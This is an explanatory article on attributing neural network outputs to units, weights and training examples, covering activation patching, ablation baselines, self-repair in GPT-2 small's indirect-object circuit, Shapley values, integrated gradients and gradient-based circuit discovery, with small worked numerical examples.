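# Attributing a neural network's output to units, weights and training examples

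## Weights, activations and the question of what caused one output

In neural network research, attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the things that produced it. If a language model produces one word rather than another, or an image classifier mislabels a photograph, attribution tries to identify which parts of the network or which training examples were responsible. Much of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. Attribution is usually difficult even with complete data. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of AlphaGo, the network that beat human champions at Go. An observer can record all of its parameters and internal states in detail and still not know why it played a particular move.

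### The forward pass

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Running the formula on an input is called a forward pass. The intermediate values it produces are called activations, and they differ from input to input. A unit is any part that the architecture supplies, from a single neuron up to a whole layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron by its weights alone. One set of input weights determines the pattern the neuron responds to, and one set of output weights determines what it adds to the next stage. The neuron's activation is a separate number that measures how strongly it responds to a particular input.

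Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the start of a running total, the residual stream, with one total for each position in the text. Every layer adds two things to it. Attention heads add information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is a block of neurons, adds the result of a calculation on that position alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after L layers as

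h_L = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to L,

where h_0 is the vector of the original token. At the last position a final matrix converts the total into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because that final matrix is linear, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write each logit as a sum with one term for every attention head, one for every MLP and one for the token itself.

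This sum is an incomplete attribution for two reasons. First, transformers rescale the residual stream between blocks by an amount that depends on everything in it, so the sum is exact only if we treat that scale as constant. Second, and more importantly, the sum counts only what each component adds to the logits directly, but an early component also changes the input to later ones. Ferrando and colleagues expand a simplified network with one attention head in each of two layers and get four terms: the input alone, each head alone, and a path through both heads. The sum by component credits that last path to the second head, although the path would not exist without the first.

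The loss is a number that measures how bad an output was. For a language model, it is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. The gradient of a number with respect to a set of quantities lists, for each quantity, the rate at which the number would change if that quantity alone changed slightly. A training step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculus gives the rate at which a logit changes with an activation.

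### What a part can do and what it did

A network with two neurons is enough to show most of the trouble. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Let

h1 = ReLU(x1 − 2), h2 = ReLU(x2), y = 5·h1 + h2.

The weights alone don't show which neuron produced a particular output, because each neuron's contribution also depends on its activation. The output weight of h1 is five times that of h2, which makes h1 look more important. But on the input (1, 4), h1 is 0 and h2 is 4, so the whole output of 4 comes from h2. On the input (3, 1), with the same weights, both activations are 1 and h1 contributes 5 of the output of 6.

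The global question is what a part of the network can do. For example, h1 can add five for every unit by which x1 exceeds 2, and it can never subtract. The per-input question is what the part did on a particular input. Philosophers make the same distinction between general and actual causation. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate it with AlphaGo. Asking whether a certain kind of formation by the opponent typically leads AlphaGo to invade is a question about general causation, while asking which part of the current board led to a particular move is about actual causation.

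Research on circuits is divided in the same way. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts claimed to be enough to produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that looks for the circuit of a whole capability, and judges it over a dataset of queries, from work that traces how the model reached its decision on a single query. A good answer to one question is weak evidence about the other. For example, if x1 never exceeded 2 in the dataset, h1 would score zero on every query in it, but h1 would still dominate the output on the first input where x1 exceeded 2.

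The opposite error also occurs in large networks, where a large weight suggests a role that the component never plays. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, studied models at the AI company Anthropic and found large virtual weights (direct linear connections, obtained by multiplying the matrices between two components) joining components that are never active together on real text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a slightly different case in a one-layer transformer. There the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the continuation, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Unlike h1 on (1, 4), this connection is active whenever "IN" appears, but other paths to the output outweigh it.

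### Target, baseline and kind of part

An attribution score is the number a method assigns to a part as its contribution. The claim "all of it comes from h2" depends not only on the network but also on three choices: what number to explain, what to compare it with, and what sort of part can receive credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make a similar case about methods that assign credit to parts of the input. They cite a comparison of six such methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to choices that the methods leave unstated.

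The target is the number to be explained. Suppose the small network has a second output, z = 5·h1. On (3, 1), y is 6 and z is 5. Most of y comes from h1, but only h2 explains why y is higher than z, because h1 raises both outputs equally. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) applied this kind of comparison to language models, explaining why a model predicts a target token instead of a particular alternative, the foil. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, give the example prompt "Amanda was respected by some". The preference for "waitresses" over "waitress" is due to "some", while the preference for a waitress over "pictures" is due mainly to "respected".

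Even the scale used to measure the target affects the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, using activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures the change in the target. The tests compared two targets, the probability of the right answer and the difference between two logits. Using probability put more of the effect on the last token of the subject's name. When the experimenters replaced tokens in the prompt with others, a ratio measuring this was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the logit difference. When they added random noise to the prompt instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. Changing how they disrupted the prompt thus moved the result about as much as changing the target did.

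That second change concerns the baseline, the reference value or counterfactual input we measure a contribution against. In the two-neuron network, a unit's score is its output weight times the difference between its activation and its baseline activation. The scores always add up to the output minus the baseline output.

| Input | Baseline | Score of h1 | Score of h2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
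| (3, 1) | both activations zero | +5 | +1 | 6 |
| (3, 1) | the input (1, 4) | +5 | −3 | 2 |
| (3, 1) | the input (4, 0) | −5 | +1 | −4 |
| (1, 4) | both activations zero | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| (1, 4) | the input (3, 1) | −5 | +3 | −2 |

On (3, 1), the score of h1 goes from +5 to −5 with no change to the network or the input. I think most readers will find the last row more instructive, because h1 is inactive there but still has the largest score in absolute terms. That is because its inactivity is the main change from (3, 1).

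*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) repeats an attribution with a second baseline on the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-variable model of chaos, and concludes that a different baseline amounts to a different question. Neither baseline is the correct one, and a variable may look important merely because its value lies far from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list four common baselines: all zeros, the average over the data, a sample from the training set, and one built for the purpose, such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence. Zero is convenient, but a network may never have an activation of zero in practice, in which case the score compares the output with a state that does not occur.

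The remaining choice is which kind of part to credit. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, call the set of parts that can receive credit the basis, and they run one method over several bases: attention heads and MLP blocks, the connections between those, single neurons, and learned features. A feature is a direction in activation space, usually learned by an auxiliary model and meant to stand for one concept. Changing the basis can change how credit is divided. The hidden layer of the small network can also be described by the sum a = h1 + h2 and the difference b = h1 − h2, so that y = 3a + 2b. For the input (3, 1), a is 2 and b is 0, so against a baseline of zero the whole output of 6 belongs to a. The basis of neurons gave 5 to h1 and 1 to h2, and both divisions are arithmetically exact.

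Barez and colleagues point out that ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons of an MLP a natural basis, while nothing in the residual stream singles out any basis. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which is why researchers look for features.

Even after all three choices are settled, scoring each part separately may miss the causes. Suppose the target is whether y is above zero. On the input (3, 1), y is above zero, and it stays above zero if one removes only h1 (y falls to 1) or only h2 (y falls to 5). Neither removal alone changes the answer, but removing both neurons does. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such redundancy is very common in neural networks, because a layer has many neurons and some of them are likely to have similar effects. Finding the causes may then require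 searching over sets of parts, and the number of sets doubles with each part added.

### Where credit can go, and on what evidence

An output can be attributed to units, features, weights or training examples. Units and features have activations, so their scores describe a particular forward pass. A weight has the same value on every pass, but its effect depends on the activation it multiplies; the weight of 5 in the example contributes nothing on (1, 4). Training examples affect the output only through the weights they helped to set. An example's influence is the estimated change in the output if that example had been left out of training or had counted for more or less.

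Older work assigns credit to pixels or words of the input and calls those "features", a different use of the term. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that attribution to inputs, to training data and to internal components developed in separate communities but uses the same few techniques: perturbing something and observing the output, taking a gradient, or fitting a simple linear approximation.

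The evidence comes from weights, activations and gradients. For h1 in the example they are as follows.

| Quantity | On (1, 4) | On (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output weight of h1 | 5 | 5 |
| Activation of h1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slope of y with respect to h1 | 5 | 5 |
| Slope of y with respect to x1 | 0 | 5 |
| Slope of y with respect to the output weight | 0 | 1 |

No row is enough by itself. The activation shows that h1 responded to (3, 1), but not whether the response affected y. The slope with respect to h1 is 5 even on (1, 4), where h1 contributed nothing, because the slope measures how sensitive y is to a change in h1, not how much h1 contributed. Multiplying the activation by the slope gives h1's contribution relative to a baseline of zero, which is 0 on (1, 4) and 5 on (3, 1).

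Most methods combine weights and activations. Ameisen and colleagues score a connection between two features on a prompt by multiplying the first feature's activation by the weight that joins them. A common gradient method, which Arora and colleagues use for comparison, multiplies the target's gradient with respect to a unit's activation by the difference between that activation and its baseline. Patching takes an activation from one input, inserts it into the network's run on another, and uses the weights to compute the rest of that run.

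Gradients with respect to weights determine what a training step changes. The last row of the table is 0 on (1, 4), and so are the gradients for h1's input weight and threshold. A training step on that example would therefore leave h1 unchanged, whatever the loss, and could change the output on (3, 1) only through h2.

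## Measuring a unit's contribution by changing its activation

The most direct way to measure a unit's contribution is to change its activation during a forward pass, run the later layers on the new value, and see how much the target changes. The result depends on the replacement value and on how the rest of the network responds to it.

### The patching procedure

Activation patching takes the new value from a run on a second input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". The steps are:

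1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, and a target such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and store its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one unit's activation with the stored value.
4. Let all later layers compute from that value, and record the target.
5. Repeat for every other unit of interest.

Step 5 costs one forward pass per unit, which is why researchers working on large models often estimate the effects with gradients first. To compare units, it helps to rescale the change:

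patch score = (target after patching − target on the Colosseum prompt) / (target on the Louvre prompt − target on the Colosseum prompt).

Suppose the target is 4 on the Colosseum prompt, −3 on the Louvre prompt and 0.5 after the patch. The score is then −3.5/−7 = 0.5, so the patch moved the output halfway from Rome to Paris. A score can be above 1 if the patch overshoots, or below 0 if it pushes the output the other way (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

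The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching from the Louvre prompt finds units that handle the landmark, while patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would find units that handle the language of the prompt. A unit that does the same thing on both prompts scores zero, even if the model could not answer without it, so a unit that makes the model predict a place name would not show up in the Colosseum experiment.

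The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Patching either the head or the neuron with its activation from a prompt of random words breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary. In the opposite direction, patching the head's "Nobel Peace" activation into the random-word run doesn't produce "Prize", because the word "Peace" is still missing. Patching the neuron alone does, because its stored activation already reflects the head's output. A late unit can therefore look sufficient by itself even when its activation depends on earlier units.

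### Zero, a mean or a counterfactual value

Replacing an activation in order to remove a unit's contribution is called ablation. There are three common replacements.

| Replacement | Question it answers | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the unit added nothing? | Later layers may never receive a zero there in normal use |
| Mean over a dataset | What if the unit stopped varying with the input? | The mean may match no real input |
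| Value from another input | What if the unit acted as it does on that input? | The value may not fit the rest of the context |

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, preferred replacing a unit's activation with its mean to setting it to zero, because later parts of a network may rely on the unit's average output as a constant. Setting the activation to zero removes that constant along with the information the unit carries. If a head outputs a person's name, using the mean removes the information about which name it was but keeps the fact that it was a name. In their experiments, zero ablation gave noisy results.

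Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three replacements on one scale. Take two matched prompts, one stating a truth and the other a falsehood. Let m be the midpoint of the unit's activations on the two prompts, and Δ its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on the current one. A replacement value v then has the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The unit's own activation is at λ = 1, its activation on the other prompt is at λ = −1, and the midpoint m is at λ = 0. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true prompt and 4 on the false one. When we explain the true prompt, m is 5 and Δ is −2, so replacing the activation with zero gives λ = −5, far past the false prompt's value at λ = −1. Replacing it with a mean of about 5 would be close to neutral here. But Ahmad and colleagues point out that the mean isn't neutral for every pair, because when Δ is small, even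 a small difference between the mean and m puts λ far from 0.

Zero ablation can get the sign of a unit's contribution wrong. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model where only the final rescaling follows those heads. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the other components' contributions to the logits grow. For one head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been pushing that logit up.

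The choice of replacement value does not always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, repeated their zero-ablation experiments on five models using means instead of zeros, and their main findings held. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend counterfactual values in most situations because these isolate one difference between prompts and tend to keep activations closer to normal. However, inserting a value from one prompt into another can still produce a combination of activations that no single input would.

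### Reading a contribution off the logits

Direct logit attribution replaces nothing. It takes the vector that a unit adds to the residual stream at the last position and measures how far that vector points towards a particular token:

direct contribution of unit u to token t = (o_u · w_t)/σ.

Here o_u is the unit's output vector, w_t is the token's vector in the final matrix (including the fixed gains of the normalisation), and σ is the scale by which the model divided the residual stream on this run. Every unit's score can be computed from one forward pass.

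These scores are the terms of the sum by component from the previous section, so they also leave out effects that pass through later layers. A unit at an earlier position in the text has a direct contribution of exactly zero, because its information can reach the last position only through an attention head. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues note in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) that this makes the method less informative for early layers. Patching captures these effects because it recomputes the later layers after changing the unit's activation.

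In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters on factual recall. For most layers and prompts, ablation showed a smaller effect than direct logit attribution, even though ablating a unit also disturbs everything that depends on it. Two tiny models in the paper show how this can happen. In both, x equals the input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is a later component. Let u be 3.

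- If f = −x, the later component erases whatever x writes. The output is 0 with x in place and 0 with x removed.
- If f is 0 while x is intact and 3 once x is gone, the later component repairs the loss. The output is 3 in both cases.

In both models, direct logit attribution gives x a score of 3 and ablation gives it a score of 0. Neither score shows whether the later component was erasing x's contribution or repairing its loss. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the later component's contribution before and after the ablation.

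Real cases fall in between. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair.

### Two units that can each do the job

The simplest case of redundancy needs only two units. Let

y = min(1, h1 + h2),

with h1 = h2 = 1 and a baseline of zero for both. Removing h1 leaves y at 1, and so does removing h2. Removing both takes y to 0. Single ablations therefore give each unit a score of 0, although together they produced the whole output. Starting from the baseline and restoring one unit at a time gives each a score of 1, which adds up to twice the output.

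Shapley values, which come from game theory, resolve this by averaging over orders. Start with every unit at its baseline, switch the units on one after another, and credit each with the change it causes. If h1 comes first, it gets 1 and h2 gets 0. If h2 comes first, the credit is the other way round. The average is ½ each, and the scores add up to the output. For n units the formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

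where S runs over all sets of units that exclude i, and v(S) is the output when only the units in S are active.

The calculation can require a separate run for each set of units. Two units need four runs: neither, h1 only, h2 only, and both. In general, n units need up to 2^n runs, the same number Arora and colleagues give for a complete causal account of n components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so an exact calculation would take about 2 × 10^43 runs for a single prompt. In practice, researchers average over a sample of sets.

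Even exact Shapley values lose information, as a comparison with two other functions shows. All three functions output 1 when h1 = h2 = 1.

| Function | Effect of removing one unit | Effect of removing both | Shapley value of each | Joint effect minus the sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, h1 + h2) | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| (h1 + h2)/2 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| max(0, h1 + h2 − 1) | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |

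Every Shapley value in the table is ½, even though the two units are interchangeable in the top row, independent in the middle row and both indispensable in the bottom row. The quantity in the last column differs across the three cases. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity an interaction and extends it to larger sets of units. Someone who wants to know whether disabling one unit would stop a behaviour needs the interactions as well as the Shapley values.

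### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

In the best-known study of this kind, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that was already tiny by 2022 standards, continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They built sentences from 15 templates, and their target was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

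For the counterfactual, Wang and colleagues kept the template but used three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and no answer stood out. They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes a unit's output only along chosen paths. To test one head's effect on the logits, they replaced its activation with the one from the three-name sentence, held every other attention head at its original output, and recomputed the MLPs. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly raised the target. They called these heads name movers because they attend to a name and copy it to the output. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lowered the target.

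Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found four in layers 7 and 8. These heads attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to both mentions of that name. Tracing what influences these four led to heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To test it, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its mean over three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference.

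The account also predicted that repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes, because the model would be relying on repetition to rule out a name. Adding a sentence about Mary increased the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about John, as a control, lowered it to 0.4%.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They identified the eight strongest of these backup name movers. One of the negative heads also began to raise the logit difference. Someone relying on this ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

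The backup heads also exposed a weakness in the 87% figure. A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads matched the full model's performance about as well, so comparing overall performance cannot detect missing backup heads. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and checked whether the two still agreed. The two agreed when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class, but a search for the worst sets found disagreements of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

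### What later work found

Later work has confirmed much of the circuit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced it in the larger GPT-2 medium and concluded that part of it is a general procedure for copying one item from a list of options. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) identified all three name movers and both negative name movers from the weights alone. The task has become a standard benchmark. When Jantsch and colleagues patched all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task, about 900 had a negligible effect.

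It is less clear that such a circuit is specific to one task. Li and Subramani used gradient-based estimates to extract circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks, including this one. Mostly the same components recurred across examples of one task. But ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one extraction method and 5.4 with another. Finding that a component is necessary for a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the component is specialised for that behaviour.

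Most of the follow-up work has been about the backups. Wang and colleagues guessed that they came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without dropout and still compensated. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from other attention layers contributing more, and some from late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's logit but lowered it less after the ablation.

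Rushing and Nanda extended the result to single heads and ordinary text. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. They attributed perhaps 30% of the repair to the final rescaling, and doubted that self-repair has a single clear mechanism.

Gong and colleagues studied the interaction in GPT-2 small. On their prompts, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To find backups without knowing them in advance, they ablated each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other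 head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model alone and 50% by chance. This method avoids the 2^n problem only because someone has already identified the main units.

Do backups switch on when something fails, or were they active all along? Ahmad and colleagues argue for the second view. On a true-or-false task in four models, they varied the dose λ of the main neurons and measured the contribution of later components. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1 it followed a straight line,

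E(λ) = own + γλ,

for 68 of the 81 components tested. When γ is negative, the component opposes the main signal in the intact model, and its contribution rises as that signal fades. What looks like a rescue is then an existing opposition letting go. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the "Mary and John" task fitted this pattern.

That may not be the whole explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. These heads fetch information from earlier in the text. Suppression by later heads faded almost to nothing, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, and the backup response grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected later heads affected the suppressing heads but did not reproduce the backup response. The backups in this model therefore seem to depend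 on indirect routes, which a simple link between two components would not capture.

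## Estimating contributions with gradients and learned masks

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for everything it tests, so testing every connection between components takes a lot of computation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 such connections in GPT-2 small. Gradients can estimate the effect of patching all of them from a few passes. The estimates are poor where the target responds nonlinearly to an activation, and later gradient methods differ mainly in how they handle this.

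### Activation difference times gradient

Let f be the target, a the activation of one unit on the prompt of interest, and a′ its value on the counterfactual prompt. Patching measures f(a′) − f(a). Close to a, a smooth function nearly follows its tangent line, so

f(a′) − f(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a,

with the derivative taken at a. Reversing the sign gives the unit's estimated contribution relative to the baseline a′. If the activation is a vector, such as the output of an attention head, the product becomes a dot product.

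Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, gives the derivative of the target with respect to every activation in the network in one backward pass. Scoring all the units therefore takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass. Arora and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers rediscovered this method, which was already known as input times gradient, and renamed it attribution patching.

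The two-neuron network from the first section, y = 5·h1 + h2 with h1 = ReLU(x1 − 2), shows when the estimate is exact. The output is linear in h1, so the estimate for h1 is always right, but the estimate for x1 can be wrong. On the input (3, 1), lowering x1 to 1 reduces y by 5, because h1 falls from 1 to 0 as x1 reaches 2 and then stays at 0. The slope at the input is 5 and x1 changes by −2, so the estimate is −10. On (1, 4), raising x1 to 3 adds 5 to y, but the estimate is 0 because the slope there is 0.

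An estimate of zero is the more serious error, because the unit is left out of the results. For example, the units h1 and h2 are redundant when y = min(1, h1 + h2) and h1 = h2 = 1. Their sum is 2, which is above the ceiling of 1, so a small change in either unit leaves y unchanged. Both derivatives, and therefore both estimates, are zero.

In this case the gradient agrees with single-unit patching, but it can also misestimate the effect of patching, even in a function of one unit. If y = min(1, h) and h = 2, the gradient is zero, but setting h to zero changes y from 1 to 0. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same failure in language models, where the gradient at the original prompt underestimates the effect of patching even important connections if the loss is flat around that prompt.

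### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the average slope between the baseline and the actual input instead of the slope at one end. For activations a and baseline a′, the score of unit i is

IG_i = (a_i − a′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂a_i (a′ + t(a − a′)) dt.

As t goes from 0 to 1, all the activations move together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values.

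For the redundant pair with baseline (0, 0), the path is h1 = h2 = t and the sum is 2t. While t is below ½, the sum is below 1 and both slopes are 1, and after that both slopes are 0. Each slope therefore integrates to ½, so each unit scores ½.

The two scores add up to 1, the output minus the baseline output. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the rate at which f changes with t is the sum over units of (a_i − a′_i) times the slope for unit i. Integrating this rate over the path gives the total change in f, and integrating each unit's term gives that unit's score, so the scores add up to the total change.

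Shapley values also gave ½ and ½ here, but the two methods can disagree. They do for y = h1 · h2², again with both units at 1 and a baseline of zero. Both units are indispensable, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Along the straight path, the slope for h1 is t² and the slope for h2 is 2t², so integrated gradients gives ⅓ and ⅔. Both divisions are complete. Like Shapley values, integrated gradients can't distinguish the previous section's three examples, because it gives each unit ½ whether the two are redundant, independent or both indispensable.

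Researchers usually approximate the integral with an average over m points. With five evenly spaced points ending at the actual activations, the slopes for the redundant pair are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each unit scores 0.4 and the total is 0.8. With 25 points, each unit scores 0.48. With one point, the method reduces to the plain gradient and each unit scores 0.

### Scoring connections

Edge attribution patching applies the gradient estimate to connections between components. For a connection from component u to a later component v, the score is

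(z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂(input of v),

where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the original and counterfactual prompts, and L is a loss, usually the target with its sign reversed. The first factor depends only on u and the second only on v, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every pair.

Hanna and colleagues combined this with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in five proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the five gradients. This also lets researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the target, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones and works for any task. The plain method gives every connection a score of 0 with this target, because the divergence is at its minimum at the original prompt and its gradient there is zero.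 EAP-IG avoids this problem because the gradient is not zero at the blended inputs.

To compare the methods, Hanna and colleagues built circuits of increasing size for six tasks in GPT-2 small. They replaced every connection outside the circuit with its counterfactual value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), the plain gradient found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections. The other methods all gave a high score to a connection the circuit needs, from the token embeddings to the first MLP block. On a task about categories ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems"), a circuit of 2,000 connections chosen with the plain gradient recovered about half the performance, while one of the same size chosen with EAP-IG using KL divergence recovered all of it.

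EAP-IG did not always match actual patching. On the "Mary and John" task, with the logit difference as the target, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the original performance, while those from patching quickly passed 0.8. The order was reversed on the category task, but Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have done so well by leaving out heads that hurt performance.

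EAP-IG's advantage over the plain gradient came from matching patching results more closely on the top 50 or so connections, which are the ones that matter for building a small circuit. Surprisingly, its total error in estimating patching effects was not consistently lower.

The scores that EAP-IG and its counterpart for units give to parts inside the network need not add up to the change in the output, because an internal activation may change unevenly while the input moves along its straight line. For example, let h = ReLU(x − 1) and y = h², and move x from 0 to 2. Then h stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises to 1 in the second. The average slope of y with respect to h along the path is ½, so multiplying it by the total change in h gives ½, but y rises by 1. A corrected version called conductance multiplies the slope at each step by the change in h at that step and adds up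 the results, which gives 1 in the limit of many steps. Arora and colleagues describe the uncorrected formula as technically wrong but found that the two formulas agree closely on language models.

### Changing the backward pass

Relevance propagation handles flat regions by replacing the derivative, for some operations, with a rule designed to pass on all the credit. It still works backwards from the target in a single pass. Arora and colleagues describe two versions for transformers, AttnLRP and RelP.

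Many current models use the activation function SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input z by a gate between 0 and 1. SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 near z = −1.28. The derivative there is 0, so an ordinary gradient assigns no credit to the input. RelP instead treats the gate as a constant, which is 0.22 at this point. Since 0.22 × (−1.28) = −0.28, the rule accounts for the whole output. RelP treats the scale in the normalisation step as a constant for the same reason.

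Products need another rule. If y = u · g with u = 2 and g = 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for each, a total of 12. Relevance methods halve each factor's credit to 3, so the total equals the output.

The two versions differ most in how they treat attention. An attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then uses those weights to combine information from them. RelP treats the weights as constants, so it gives no credit to anything that influenced where the head attended. AttnLRP divides credit between the weights and the information they select. This matters for the "Mary and John" circuit, where four heads affect the output by changing where the name movers attend.

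Jantsch and colleagues use a related method that needs no counterfactual prompt. They propagate the output token's vector backwards through the network, holding the activations fixed at their values on the prompt. Each activation's score is its dot product with the vector that reaches it. They handle the attention weights with AttnLRP's approximation, so the method loses completeness.

They tested the method on prompt tokens by measuring the probability of the correct answer after deleting the highest-scoring tokens, and again after keeping only those tokens. On factual prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap between the two results was 28.1 points for their method, 14.6 for integrated gradients and 8.7 for input times gradient, which was hardly better than the 8.6 for randomly chosen tokens.

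The choice of method can change which components appear responsible. Li and Subramani scored the same components on the same examples with EAP-IG and RelP and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for a given task overlapped by 0.23 (the number of components they share divided by the number in either). EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. At least one of the methods must be missing a good deal, but the disagreement alone does not show which.

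### What complete scores cannot guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a limit on a large group of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. The theorems concern attribution to a model's inputs, but the same reasoning applies to a hidden layer's activations, because the rest of the network is a function of them.

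The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its scores always add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score equals the score it would get from its own function alone.

It also assumes that the input in question can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood being studied. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

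Suppose someone wants to use an input's score to decide between two hypotheses about how the output depends on that input near its current value, for example that the output rises with it or that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case probabilities of deciding correctly when one or the other hypothesis is true. The theorem states that for any decision rule based on the scores,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

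A coin flip achieves 1, so in the worst case the scores are no help at all.

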